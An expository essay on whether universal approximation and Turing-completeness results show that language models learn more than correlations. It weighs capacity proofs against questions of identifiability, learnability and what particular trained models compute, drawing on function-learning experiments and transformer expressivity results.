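# Does the ability to represent any function show that a language model has learned more than correlations?

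## The dispute and its terms

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous quantities of text, and researchers disagree about what the models learn. Critics hold that they learn only correlations, roughly which words tend to occur together. A common mathematical reply is that language models are neural networks and neural networks can represent any function, so the criticism must be false. The usual response is that a capability that exists in principle must be demonstrated in practice before anyone can dismiss the limitation.

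The criticism is mostly known as "stochastic parrot", a name from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning". A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, separates at least seven claims that people now make with the label, including that models are brittle pattern-matchers, that they lack the right internal process for reasoning, that they have no real goals, and that nobody can hold them accountable for what they assert. A theorem about functions has no bearing on accountability, but it might bear on the narrower claim that models trained only to predict text are "fundamentally limited to repeating the surface-level statistical correlations in their training corpora". A group at MIT wrote that claim down as a testable hypothesis, which The Decoder's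 *Language models defy stochastic parrot narrative display semantic learning* reproduces.

### Networks, training and prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement as layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The wiring of the layers is the architecture. An architecture with one particular setting of its weights gives one mapping from inputs to outputs. An architecture's expressive capacity is the set of all mappings it could produce under some setting of its weights.

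Training searches for a setting of the network's weights that does the task well. The network processes an example, a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one, and an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss changes as that weight changes. After millions or billions of examples, these small adjustments produce a network that does the task well. No engineer writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so people can dispute what that rule is.

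A language model is trained on stretches of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. Its main component, attention, updates the representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the representation of "it" can include information from "class". After training a model to predict text, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers.

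### The argument from capacity

Written out in steps, the mathematical reply to the critics runs as follows.

1. A language model is a neural network.
2. Neural networks, if they are large enough, can represent any function from inputs to outputs.
3. The rules and mechanisms that critics think language models miss are functions from inputs to outputs.
4. So language models can represent those rules and mechanisms.
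5. So it is false that language models only learn correlations.

Step 2 is a loose version of a property called universal approximation, which means that for any continuous function on a bounded domain, some network in the family can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Most of the dispute is about the move from step 4 to step 5.

*Memetic Judo #3*, a forum post from the summer of 2023, reaches the conclusion through an argument about the brain. The author argues that humans are generally intelligent, that the human brain is a physical system, and that mathematical functions can approximate the behaviour of any physical system. Some function must therefore behave like a general intelligence, and since large enough networks can approximate arbitrary functions, it should "in principle be possible for stochastic parrots to be generally intelligent". This conclusion is more careful than step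 5 because it keeps the qualifier "in principle". The author also offers other kinds of evidence, such as an image generator's picture of an octopus driving a green car, which was unlikely to have been among its training images.

Commenters were less cautious. One reader objected that the ability of neural networks to represent any function proves nothing if a stochastic parrot is a particular type of network. The reader compared it to a restricted programming language, which can't express some computations even on hardware that could perform any of them. Someone replied that language models are neural networks, that neural networks provably approximate any function, and that language models therefore do too, given enough layers. Another comment treated token prediction as no narrower than "literally any possible function" from observations to actions. On this view, one possible language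 model always gives the wisest response, and it too only predicts the next token. The objector replied that this differs from predicting tokens based on regularities in the training data. The objector was talking about the models that training on text produces, while the others were talking about the models that could exist.

The neuroscientist and learning theorist Tomaso Poggio and his co-author Buchet give a more technical version in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?* (2026), which compares the transformer to a computer. An ordinary computer fetches data by numerical address, whereas an associative memory returns stored items that resemble a query. Poggio and Buchet define an "Associative Turing Machine" that repeatedly reads from such a memory and updates its own state with what it has read. In a transformer, they match the reading to attention, with conditions stored as "keys"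 ("if x is 5") and consequences as "values" ("then y is 10"), and the updating to the remaining layers. They rely on a theorem that attention-based architectures can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve, given enough time and memory. In their account, gradient descent is the programmer that writes the software into the weights, and they conclude that language models are "not just parrots mimicking speech".

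The theorem concerns what the architecture could compute. It may also need more care than a blog post allows, since Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such results often conflate one fixed transformer with a family of ever larger ones. The claim about learning rests entirely on the remark about gradient descent, and the post reports no measurement of any trained model. Poggio's other writing is less sweeping. Poggio Lab's *Machine Learning* blog series includes an entry on why not all functions are learnable. A month after the parrots post, Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, still wrote that language models lack a "World Model", a grounding in physical reality, and included a chapter on what is missing in them.

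### The demand for demonstration

The rejoinder is much older than language models. In the 1990s some psychologists defended neural networks as theories of the mind by pointing out that networks can approximate any function. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, accepted the proofs but questioned their relevance. They establish that for any given function some network, with some weights, can approximate it, but not that a particular network with, say, ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units can do so. And they concern "what networks can represent, not what they can learn". Marcus also considered a training method that adds units as it goes and, in the limit, can model any function in a broad class. He likewise objected that nothing guarantees this method an adequate solution from a plausible number of examples or a plausible number of units.

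Put at its strongest, the demand looks like this.

1. A capacity proof shows that some setting of the weights, in some network, comes close to a given function.
2. An actual model has a fixed size, and its weights came from one training procedure applied to one body of data.
3. Many different functions fit that data equally well and disagree elsewhere.
4. So a capacity proof leaves open which function the model computes, and the evidence has to come from the model itself.

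This version does not include the claim that the model has learned only correlations. People do move from "nobody has demonstrated it" to "it is not there", but the second claim needs its own evidence. Marcus argued for a claim of that kind, that a class of networks then popular could represent universal rules but could not learn to extend them beyond the training examples. Critics must meet the same demand for evidence. Millière and Buckner warn of a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because training rewards it for predicting tokens. That inference also draws a conclusion about what a trained model does without examining one.

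An example from Marcus's paper shows why step 3 is persuasive. Suppose a learner sees four pairs, 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8, and then has to give the output for 7. Most people infer the rule "copy the input" and answer 7. The rule "copy the input if it is even, otherwise subtract one" fits the four pairs just as well and gives 6. The formula x + c(x−2)(x−4)(x−6)(x−8) also reproduces all four pairs for any value of c, because the added term is zero at each of them. At 7 the formula gives 7 − 15c, which can be any number, depending on c.

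Several questions that the dispute tends to run together come apart on this one example:

- What can a network represent? Both rules, without difficulty.
- What can the data determine? Here, not the answer for 7. A million further even numbers would leave the two rules tied, whereas a single odd one would break the tie. Whether data could single out an answer, even in unlimited quantity, is a question of identifiability.
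- What does training find? That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit. Marcus notes that no learner is free of such a bias. Whether a training procedure gets to a given function with realistic data and computation is the question of learnability.
- What has this particular network learned? One has to give it a 7 and see, or look inside.

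### Three readings of "functional" and "associative"

A critic need not deny that language models learn functions rather than correlations, if that claim is read literally. A language model's output is a conditional probability, p(next token | context), which is a function of its input because each context produces one definite list of probabilities. A crude table of correlations, such as how often each word follows each other word, is a function in the same sense.

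The words fail from the other side as well, since associative parts can make up a machine that follows rules. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, writes the output of attention as a weighted average of stored values,

ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢ(q) vᵢ, with wᵢ(q) = exp(q·kᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/σ²),

where q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off as the match gets worse. That is retrieval by similarity, plainly associative, and Poggio argues that a whole transformer layer is a composition of two such memories. Opinions on how far this goes have shifted, Poggio's included. An earlier memo, *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, held that associative networks alone are too weak for language or logic and that recurrence and hidden states might turn them into powerful computing machines.

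The relevant contrast is between two kinds of learned solution, associative and functional. Associative structure consists of links between inputs and outputs, learned because the two occurred together in the training data. Functional structure is a learned rule, mechanism or procedure that gives the right output on inputs unlike those in training. There are at least three workable ways to make this distinction precise, and each needs its own test.

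One contrast is between a rule that extrapolates and a store of remembered pairs. Telling them apart requires new inputs, but not all new inputs distinguish them. A third solution for the earlier four number pairs is a memory that answers with an average of the stored outputs, weighted by how near each stored input is to the query. With a bell-shaped weighting of width 0.5, it reproduces the training pairs to within a thousandth.

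| Solution | Answer for 7 | Answer for 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 7 | 101 |
| Copy if even, otherwise subtract one | 6 | 100 |
| Similarity-weighted average of stored pairs | 7 | 8 |

The query 7 separates the two rules but not copying from remembering, because 7 lies halfway between 6 and 8 and their average happens to be the right answer. A query of 101 separates all three. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction in regions that the training data support well, "under an appropriate notion of similarity". Whether 7 counts as interpolation depends on that notion. As a magnitude, 7 is inside the training range, but written in binary it ends in 1, which none of the training inputs do.

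On another reading, learning more than correlations means learning causal mechanisms. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and a system that has learned this correlation will forecast well as long as it only observes. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the forecast should not change, but a system that has learned only the correlation will predict a storm. The test is whether the system can predict the effects of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Structural causal models formalize this with a set of functions that determine each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. A curve relating barometer readings to storms can extrapolate perfectly to pressures nobody has yet recorded, because the correlation holds there too, and still fail this test.

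The last reading concerns how the network gets its answers, whether by one general algorithm or by a pile of heuristics that happen to work on most cases. A network that tracks the grammatical subject will continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", while one that agrees with the nearest noun will continue it with "is", although the two behave alike on most ordinary sentences. Behaviour on awkward cases hints at which method a network uses, but the direct test is to inspect its internal activity. Millière and Buckner distinguish two grades of inspection. Researchers can train a small classifier to read a feature, such as whether the subject is plural, from that activity, which shows only that the information is present. Or they can erase the feature and check whether the verbs go wrong, which shows whether the network uses it. (This too is an intervention, but on the network's own states,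 whereas the barometer test concerns variables in the world.) *Against LLM Reductionism* relies on evidence from inspection when it answers the critics, arguing without any premise about universal approximation that small transformers trained on modular addition have learned fully general algorithms.

### Where the extrapolation test comes from

Psychologists had the same argument about people. They disagreed about whether someone learning how one quantity depends on another abstracts a rule or remembers cases. In 1963 J. D. Carroll described the two extremes. A pure associator stores every pair and answers a new input with the response stored for the most similar input, so its answers never leave the range it was taught. A pure rule-learner also applies the rule to inputs outside the training range, but within that range the two can give the same answers.

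In *Extrapolation* (1997), DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel tested this on 108 undergraduates. Each saw a bar showing the dose of an unknown substance, adjusted a second bar to predict the level of arousal it would cause, and then saw the correct level. Doses could run from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used doses between 30 and 70. The hidden relationship was linear (y = 2.2x + 30) for a third of the students and exponential or quadratic for the others. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, 15 each below, within and above the training range. In the linear condition, the correct responses in training ran from 96 to 184. The correct response to a dose of 99 is about 248, so a pure associator's response would have fallen some 60 units short.

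By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by an average of 2.4 units on a 250-point scale. For new doses within the training range, they were off by 3.2. For doses outside it, their predictions went far beyond any response they had learned, and in the right direction, but were consistently too low for the linear function and too high for the other two. Of the 36 students in the quadratic condition, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end and two not at all. Those two gave flat runs of responses they had already learned, much as Carroll's associator would. DeLosh and colleagues point out that training and interpolation scores alone would not have shown these differences. In a second experiment, nobody told the 24 participants that there was a relationship to find, yet their extrapolations were nearly the same as those in the first experiment's quadratic condition.

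They then ran four computer models on the same task. The purely associative one linked input units to output units and let similar magnitudes activate one another. This allowed some extrapolation beyond the trained range, but the model barely extrapolated at any setting the researchers tried. Two models that fitted polynomial rules extrapolated freely but did not reproduce the pattern of human errors; one of them was too accurate on the linear and quadratic functions to match people. A hybrid called EXAM matched people best. It learns exactly as the associative model does but adds a step when it responds: it retrieves the stored pair nearest to the query, calculates a slope from neighbouring pairs and continues in a straight line. Suppose it has stored 64→171 and 69.5→183, two pairs from the linear condition. The slope is 12/5.5, or about 2.18, so for a dose of 99 the model answers 183 +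 2.18 × 29.5, or about 247, compared with a true value of 248.

EXAM learns only associations and stores no global rule, yet it passes a test that was supposed to detect rules. Good extrapolation therefore does not by itself show what a learner has learned. Poor extrapolation is ambiguous too. Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people who had learned a training function very well still tended to fall back on prior knowledge when extrapolating. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) claims in its title that scoring people this way misses some who have learned the rule.

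## What networks have been proved able to represent

The argument from capacity depends on its second step, that large enough networks can represent any function. The usual source for this claim is *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989). Twenty years earlier, Minsky and Papert had shown that a simple perceptron, a network with no layer between its inputs and outputs, can represent only a narrow class of functions. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that adding one intermediate layer of units removes this restriction.

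### The universal approximation theorem

The networks in the proof compute

f(x) = β₁Ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qΨ(w_q·x + b_q).

Each of the q terms is a hidden unit with weights w and a constant b. The unit applies a fixed "squashing function" Ψ, which never decreases and rises from 0 to 1. Ψ can be a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1 or a smooth S-shaped curve. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by its own β.

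For any continuous function, any closed, bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε, some network of this form stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. A weaker guarantee covers virtually every function that comes up in applications, including functions with jumps. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, or some other measure with a finite total, some network misses by more than ε only on inputs whose combined probability is below ε. Both results allow as many hidden units as needed. Hornik and colleagues did not work out how many that is, or how fast the number grows with the number of inputs.

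A network of ten threshold units can approximate y = x² between 0 and 1. It divides the interval into ten equal pieces and outputs the square of each piece's midpoint, from 0.05² = 0.0025 on the first to 0.95² = 0.9025 on the last. One unit is always on and contributes 0.0025. The other nine switch on at x = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and the unit at x = k/10 adds 0.02k, the height of the jump there. The largest error is at x = 1, where the output is 0.0975 too low. With n units the largest error is 1/n − 1/(4n²), so a hundred units bring it below 0.01 and a thousand below 0.001.

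At x = 2 all ten units are on and the output is still 0.9025, although 2² is 4. More units don't help, since with a thousand steps the output at 2 is still only 0.999. Another network can be built for the interval from 0 to 2, but it will be wrong at 3. Some network works for each bounded region, but no single network can match x² on all of them, because its output can never exceed the sum of its positive βs, while x² grows without limit. Outside its region the step network behaves much like Carroll's pure associator.

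The number of cells the steps create also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Steps of width 0.1 divide a unit square into 100 cells, and with twenty inputs there are 10²⁰ cells. Better constructions need far fewer units for well-behaved functions, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will be enough.

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their result that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. The x² network is wrong at x = 2 because that input lies outside the region it was built for, which doesn't fit that list very well. The target is deterministic, and the network's units and weights meet the theorem's guarantee within that region.

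### "Effectively Turing machines"

Psychologists quickly took up the theorem in a dispute about how the mind works. According to "Classical" theories, the mind manipulates symbols by following explicit rules, and supporters of these theories doubted that networks could do the same. Jeffrey Elman wrote in a 1989 technical report that multilayer networks "are effectively Turing machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. If Elman was right, networks could in principle do anything that a Classical system could.

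In *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, the psycholinguist Levelt (1990) replied with a language of four words, "John", "Peter", "went" and "and". A sentence in it is a name, or several names joined by "and", followed by "went". Levelt numbers every string of these words, first the four single words, then the sixteen two-word strings, the sixty-four three-word strings and so on. A function g assigns 1 to the grammatical strings and 0 to the rest. "John went" is string 7 and gets a 1, "John Peter went" is string 21 and gets a 0, and "John and Peter went" is string 86 and gets a 1. To know the grammar, a network would have to compute g.

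The theorem does promise a network that approximates g, and Levelt shows how to build one:

1. Give string number x the weight (1/2)ˣ, so that all the weights together add up to 1. The distance between two functions is the total weight of the strings on which they clearly disagree.
2. Choose n so large that all the strings after the nth weigh less than ε together.
3. Build a network with n hidden units that reproduces g exactly on the first n strings. Hornik and colleagues proved that this is always possible.

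The network's distance from g is below ε whatever it does after string n. For a tolerance of one in a million, n = 20 is enough, because the remaining strings have a total weight of 1/2²⁰. The first twenty strings are exactly those of one or two words. So a network that accepts "John went" and "Peter went" and rejects everything else is within one in a million of g by this measure, even though it gets every sentence containing "and" wrong.

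Any other weights with a finite total have the same effect as these, because some finite set of strings always has all but ε of the weight. Levelt's last example is a grammar that embeds sentences in one another, as in "if John says Mary says it is raining, he is lying". Someone who wants to know whether a network has captured the recursion should give ten levels of embedding as much weight as one. But the theorem requires a finite total, and equal weights on infinitely many levels add up to infinity.

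Levelt was right about the theorem. The paper does not show that networks are unable to represent such grammars, and the one about John and Peter is in fact easy. A device with a handful of internal states that reads one word at a time can check strings of any length. The networks in the theorem have a fixed number of inputs and run once, with no means of repeating a step. Whether brains do any better is a fair question, which van der Velde (1993) raised in the same journal under the title *Is the brain an effective Turing machine or a finite-state machine?*

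### One pass through a transformer

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it accepts inputs of different lengths. Researchers study what transformers can represent mostly through complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the input length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, which compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit takes if gates at the same level work at once.

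A single pass through a transformer can be computed by constant-depth threshold circuits, a class called TC⁰. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, together with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, while the number of gates may grow polynomially. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. The hardest operation is the average that attention takes over up to n positions. Majority gates can compute it in constant depth, provided that the precision of the numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which has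 no majority gates and provably cannot compute majority.

Most complexity theorists expect that TC⁰ leaves out problems whose steps have to happen one after another. Evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit is a standard example, because the value of each gate depends on the gates below it. Nobody had proved this by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. These limits apply as inputs grow without bound. For inputs up to a fixed length, a large enough table could in principle hold all the answers.

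In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) establish exactly which patterns one idealised transformer can recognise. The model has fixed precision, ordinary soft attention and no explicit information about positions, and each position attends only to earlier ones. It can express order only by stating that something occurred earlier, but it can nest these conditions, as in a "c" preceded at some point by a "b" that was itself preceded by an "a". It can recognise exactly the patterns that a step-by-step machine could recognise without ever returning to an internal state it had left. It therefore cannot tell whether a symbol has occurred an odd or an even number of times, because a machine for that task has to go back and forth between two states.

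The limit comes from rounding. Attention weights add up to 1, so when attention spreads evenly over too many positions, each weight falls below the smallest number the computer can store and is rounded to zero. This makes it hard to detect even whether an "a" has occurred when there are very many of them. Li and Cotterell solve this with two layers. The first layer marks each "a" that has another "a" before it, as long as there are few enough earlier ones to detect. Detection stops after a certain number of occurrences, so the layer can mark only a limited number of positions. The second layer looks for the marked positions, which are always few enough to detect.

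Li and Cotterell also trained such transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state. They ran each task 15 times, using five random starting points with each of three learning rates. The table gives the best accuracy for some of the tasks.

| Task | Within the proved limits? | Transformer | LSTM |
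|---|---|---|---|
| Check the first symbol | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Check the last symbol | No | 64.8% | 100% |
| Check brackets nested at most two deep | No | 83.4% | 100% |
| Odd or even number of a symbol | No | 52.1% | 100% |

The transformers reached 100% on all five tasks inside the limits and on none of the seven outside. This agreement is impressive, but it doesn't quite test the rounding argument because, as Li and Cotterell point out, attention could still cover every position with 32-bit numbers and strings of at most 500 symbols. Rounding can't have forced the failures at these lengths, so they must depend partly on which solutions training finds. Deployed language models also receive information about positions, which should make a task like checking the last symbol much easier.

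### Shortcuts through automata

A fixed number of layers seems too few for a task that takes one step per symbol. A finite automaton performs tasks of this kind. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads, so an input of n symbols takes n steps. Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that a shallow transformer can often produce the same sequence of states in far fewer steps. The philosopher Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, gives a simple illustration. An automaton goes to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1. To list its states one needn't run it at all, because one can replace every 0 with A and every 1 with B, all at the same time. For the automaton that tracks odd and even, a similar trick is to count the 1s up to each position and check whether the count is even. (This requires precision that grows with the input.)

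The general result relies on a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks any automaton down into a cascade of very simple ones. A single transformer block can often simulate one of these. The standard exception is tracking five objects through a long series of arbitrary rearrangements. Liu and colleagues call these parallel calculations shortcuts. In machine learning the word more often means a solution that works only on data like the training data, but these calculations do give the right states.

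Klein uses this result to argue that architecture constrains what a language model can be a model of. According to cognitive science, Klein argues, people process sentences with structures richer than a line of words, such as trees that connect words far apart. In a transformer that generates text, however, the representation of a word can draw only on that word and earlier ones. Compare "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the transformer's activity at "fish" is the same in both because later words cannot affect it. Klein concludes that the transformer's internal format is at most linear and that it does not process language as people do. Automaton shortcuts suggest that it might instead be calculating the states of some automaton that could have produced the training text. In that case, language models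 are models of the corpus, not of the abilities people used to write it.

This is a better kind of argument than "it only predicts tokens", because it starts from a mathematical property of every transformer with this design. If no setting of the weights can do something, no trained model does it. But the conclusion goes further than the property supports. The network cannot revise what it computed at "fish", but it could represent "fish" as a noun at the position of "giant", where it has access to the whole sentence so far. Klein concedes that later positions could carry the structure of everything before them, and objects only that there is no obvious mechanism for this. Attention seems an obvious candidate, since it collects information from earlier positions. Klein has archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stands by its general argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it is about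 how a model processes sentences, and two very different processes can give the same output for every sentence.

### Writing out the steps

All these limits apply to a single pass. A model that writes a chain of thought gets another pass for every token it writes, and it can use the text as a memory. The odd-or-even task then becomes easy, because each word the model writes depends only on the previous word and the next input symbol. For the input 1011, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd".

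A transformer can simulate a Turing machine if it can write enough tokens. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the method. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records what the machine did, but it never stores the tape. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past movements to get the head's current position, looks for the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

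The gain depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write. If that number grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer stays within TC⁰. With polynomially many tokens, an idealised transformer whose attention averages over the best-matching positions can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the tokens, and precision that grows logarithmically, a transformer with ordinary soft attention can simulate every Turing machine, a property called Turing completeness.

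These proofs treat the transformer as a device that answers yes or no, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to strings. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) calls this comparison a category error and instead proves that transformers with chain of thought can represent the same probability distributions over strings as Turing machines that make random choices. This result also requires precision that grows with the length of the text. The paper finds that recurrent networks with constant precision are only as powerful as finite automata that make random choices, even with chain of thought.

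A family of ever larger feedforward networks can represent any relationship on bounded inputs to within a tolerance, but no single network in the family can represent them all. A single transformer pass at fixed precision can't either, since it can't tell whether a count is odd or even for inputs of every length. A transformer that can write unlimited intermediate text and use growing precision can represent every computable function. Most functions on strings are not computable, because programs are finite texts and there are vastly more functions than finite texts. Actual language models have limited context windows and fixed precision, so results that assume unlimited text and growing precision do not strictly describe them.

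None of this weakens the argument from capacity much. The rules that critics usually have in mind, such as those of arithmetic and grammar, are computable, and people apply them to inputs of modest length. A defender can replace "any function" with the narrower and very plausible claim that a large model, allowed to write out intermediate steps, can represent those rules for inputs of practical size.

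### A universal computer before training

Turing-completeness proofs usually describe a transformer with weights chosen by hand for the proof. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) try to prove Turing completeness for specific existing models, and then for untrained networks.

They begin with a very small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and 2 symbols, which can run any program given as part of its input. They translate it into a "lag system", which operates on a string. At each step the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For example, if the rule for "ab" gives "x", "abcd" becomes "bcdx". The translated system has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, all but 14 of which add a single symbol.

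A language model can replace the rulebook. An outer loop gives the model the first two symbols, adds its answer to the end of the string and moves forward by one symbol. Each step depends on only two symbols, so a model that applies all 1,857 rules correctly can run any program for any number of steps. The result avoids Levelt's objection because the loop supplies the repetition that the networks in the universal approximation theorem lacked, so a finite number of checks covers computations of unlimited length.

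The trained model was Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. Lewandowski and colleagues used automated trial and error to find a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every input, that got the model to apply all 1,857 rules correctly. They always took the most probable token so that the output did not vary. The prompt contains the entire rule set, so at each step the model finds a pair of symbols in a list and copies the matching entry. This is associative retrieval, which is enough for universal computation when repeated in a loop. Poggio and Buchet's "Associative Turing Machine" is based on a similar idea.

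The untrained networks had no prompt, and their random weights never changed. One small network translated each symbol into a code for the random network to process, and another translated the resulting codes back into symbols. No two symbols could share a code. Lewandowski and colleagues trained both translators on all 1,857 rules until the whole system applied every rule correctly. They tried three architectures, one of them based on attention, with 30 random initialisations of each. Every run succeeded when the codes were 64 numbers long, in some cases after only 1,000 rounds of training. The method failed below a minimum size, which differed between architectures.

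The recoding may account for most of the result, though the random network still has to combine the two symbols in each pair, because the translator sees only one at a time and the right answer depends on both. At 64 numbers each, the codes for 249 symbols come to about 16,000 numbers, or more than eight per rule. Picking one symbol out of 249 takes about eight bits of information, so the codes have ample room to store all the rules, and the translators were trained on those same rules. The random network seems to provide a rich but arbitrary way of mixing codes, while training finds codes for which the mixing gives the right results. A useful control would be to replace the random network with something much simpler, such as adding the two codes together, and count how many rules the system still gets right.

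Edelman recounts an old philosophical worry, raised by critics such as John Searle, that a snapshot of any sufficiently complex system can be matched, part by part, with a state of almost any computation. The state of a brain might then correspond to that of some of the oxygen molecules in the room. The result of Lewandowski and colleagues is more substantial than that because they fixed their code before the computation started, and the same code works at every step of every program. But the worry applies to the word "intrinsic" in their title, because the rules of this particular machine came from the trained translators and were not in the random network beforehand.

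Other researchers have reported that language models can't plan, reason mathematically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, since the models are universal computers, these failures don't reflect inherent computational limitations and can in principle be attributed to not finding the right prompt. Hornik and colleagues had reasoned similarly when they blamed networks' failures on inadequate learning or too few units.

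If a model multiplies long numbers incorrectly, universality still guarantees that some input would lead it to the right answer. Someone could write a multiplication program for the 15-state machine, encode it in the 249 symbols and run the loop. However, the method of multiplication would then come from whoever wrote the program, and the model would only look up rules. If the existence of such an input meant that the model had only been prompted badly, the same would be true of an untrained network that cannot answer any question.

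The guarantee also applies to a model running inside this loop, while the reported failures involved models in ordinary use without it. The loop is slow, since one pass through a string of 1,000 symbols takes about 1,000 calls to the model. It also needs near-perfect reliability. A model that made one mistake per thousand steps on average would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that computational complexity limits what anyone can get out of a model in practice.

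Their result does mean that these failures don't show that language models can't carry out the necessary algorithms even with a loop and unlimited memory. They use "programmability" to mean how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, and argue that training improves this rather than computational power. That seems right, but critics can restate their complaint in these terms. Saying that a model hasn't learned to multiply now means that only a prompt containing the method will get it to multiply.

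## What follows from capacity about a trained model

Even if the defenders are right about capacity, whether that answers the critics depends on what the critics mean. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot critique has survived because nobody defined it clearly, and that it fails under some interpretations and holds under others. The narrower claim that language models only learn correlations is unclear in the same way.

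### Four readings of the criticism

The claim can mean any of these:

1. The architecture cannot represent anything else.
2. The data cannot determine anything else. Text leaves open which rule or mechanism lies behind it, however much text there is.
3. Training does not find anything else. Gradient descent ends at an associative solution even where the data would support a better one.
4. This particular model has not learned anything else.

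A capacity proof refutes the claim about architecture. It leaves the claims about data, training and the individual model where they were.

A network trained only on the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8 may learn to copy any number because of its inductive bias, even though those pairs don't determine the answer for 7.

A model can therefore follow a rule that its data never singled out. One such model would refute the claim about architecture, and also the claim about training if the critic allows no exceptions. It would not refute the claim about data. If a model fails to follow the rule, that may show that this model lacks it, but training again with more data or different starting weights might still produce a model that has it.

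People who argue about stochastic parrots often mean different things by the term. When a reader of *Memetic Judo #3* objected that a stochastic parrot might be a restricted kind of network, the author answered that they had never seen the criticism applied to a specific, limited architecture, and the reply was "I've never seen anything else."

### What the sceptics' arguments are about

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments of well-known sceptics by the kind of computational limit they involve. A sceptic may hold that human-level language is not a computational process at all, that it is uncomputable, or that it is computable but would take any computer too many steps. Others accept that a computer could produce it but argue that language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, or that the models lack the capacity to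 represent it. Capacity proofs rebut only the last of these arguments.

Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that seem to make a stronger claim. Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that human-level ability requires a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and that language models don't have one. Large networks can presumably represent a world model, so Guerzhoy takes the question to be whether they can learn one from text alone. Guerzhoy treats Judea Pearl's argument that such systems cannot reason about interventions in the same way.

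The parrot argument is an exception. Guerzhoy traces it to a comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting how often such sequences occurred. For any fixed n, an n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary integers. If critics mean that language models are limited in the same way, they are making a claim about which functions the models can represent, and capacity is a relevant reply.

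The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy reads the texts. By default, Guerzhoy treats "the model cannot produce this output" as a claim about representation and "the model does not encode this mechanism" as a claim about learnability. The second rule rests on universal approximation, which suggests that networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. The rule is generous to the critics, because it replaces a claim that is probably false with one that might be true. But it also makes the number of learnability arguments weak evidence of what the critics meant. Anyone who accepts the rule also concedes that the argument from capacity does not answer most of the arguments it is used against, since capacity is the reason for classifying those arguments as claims about learnability.

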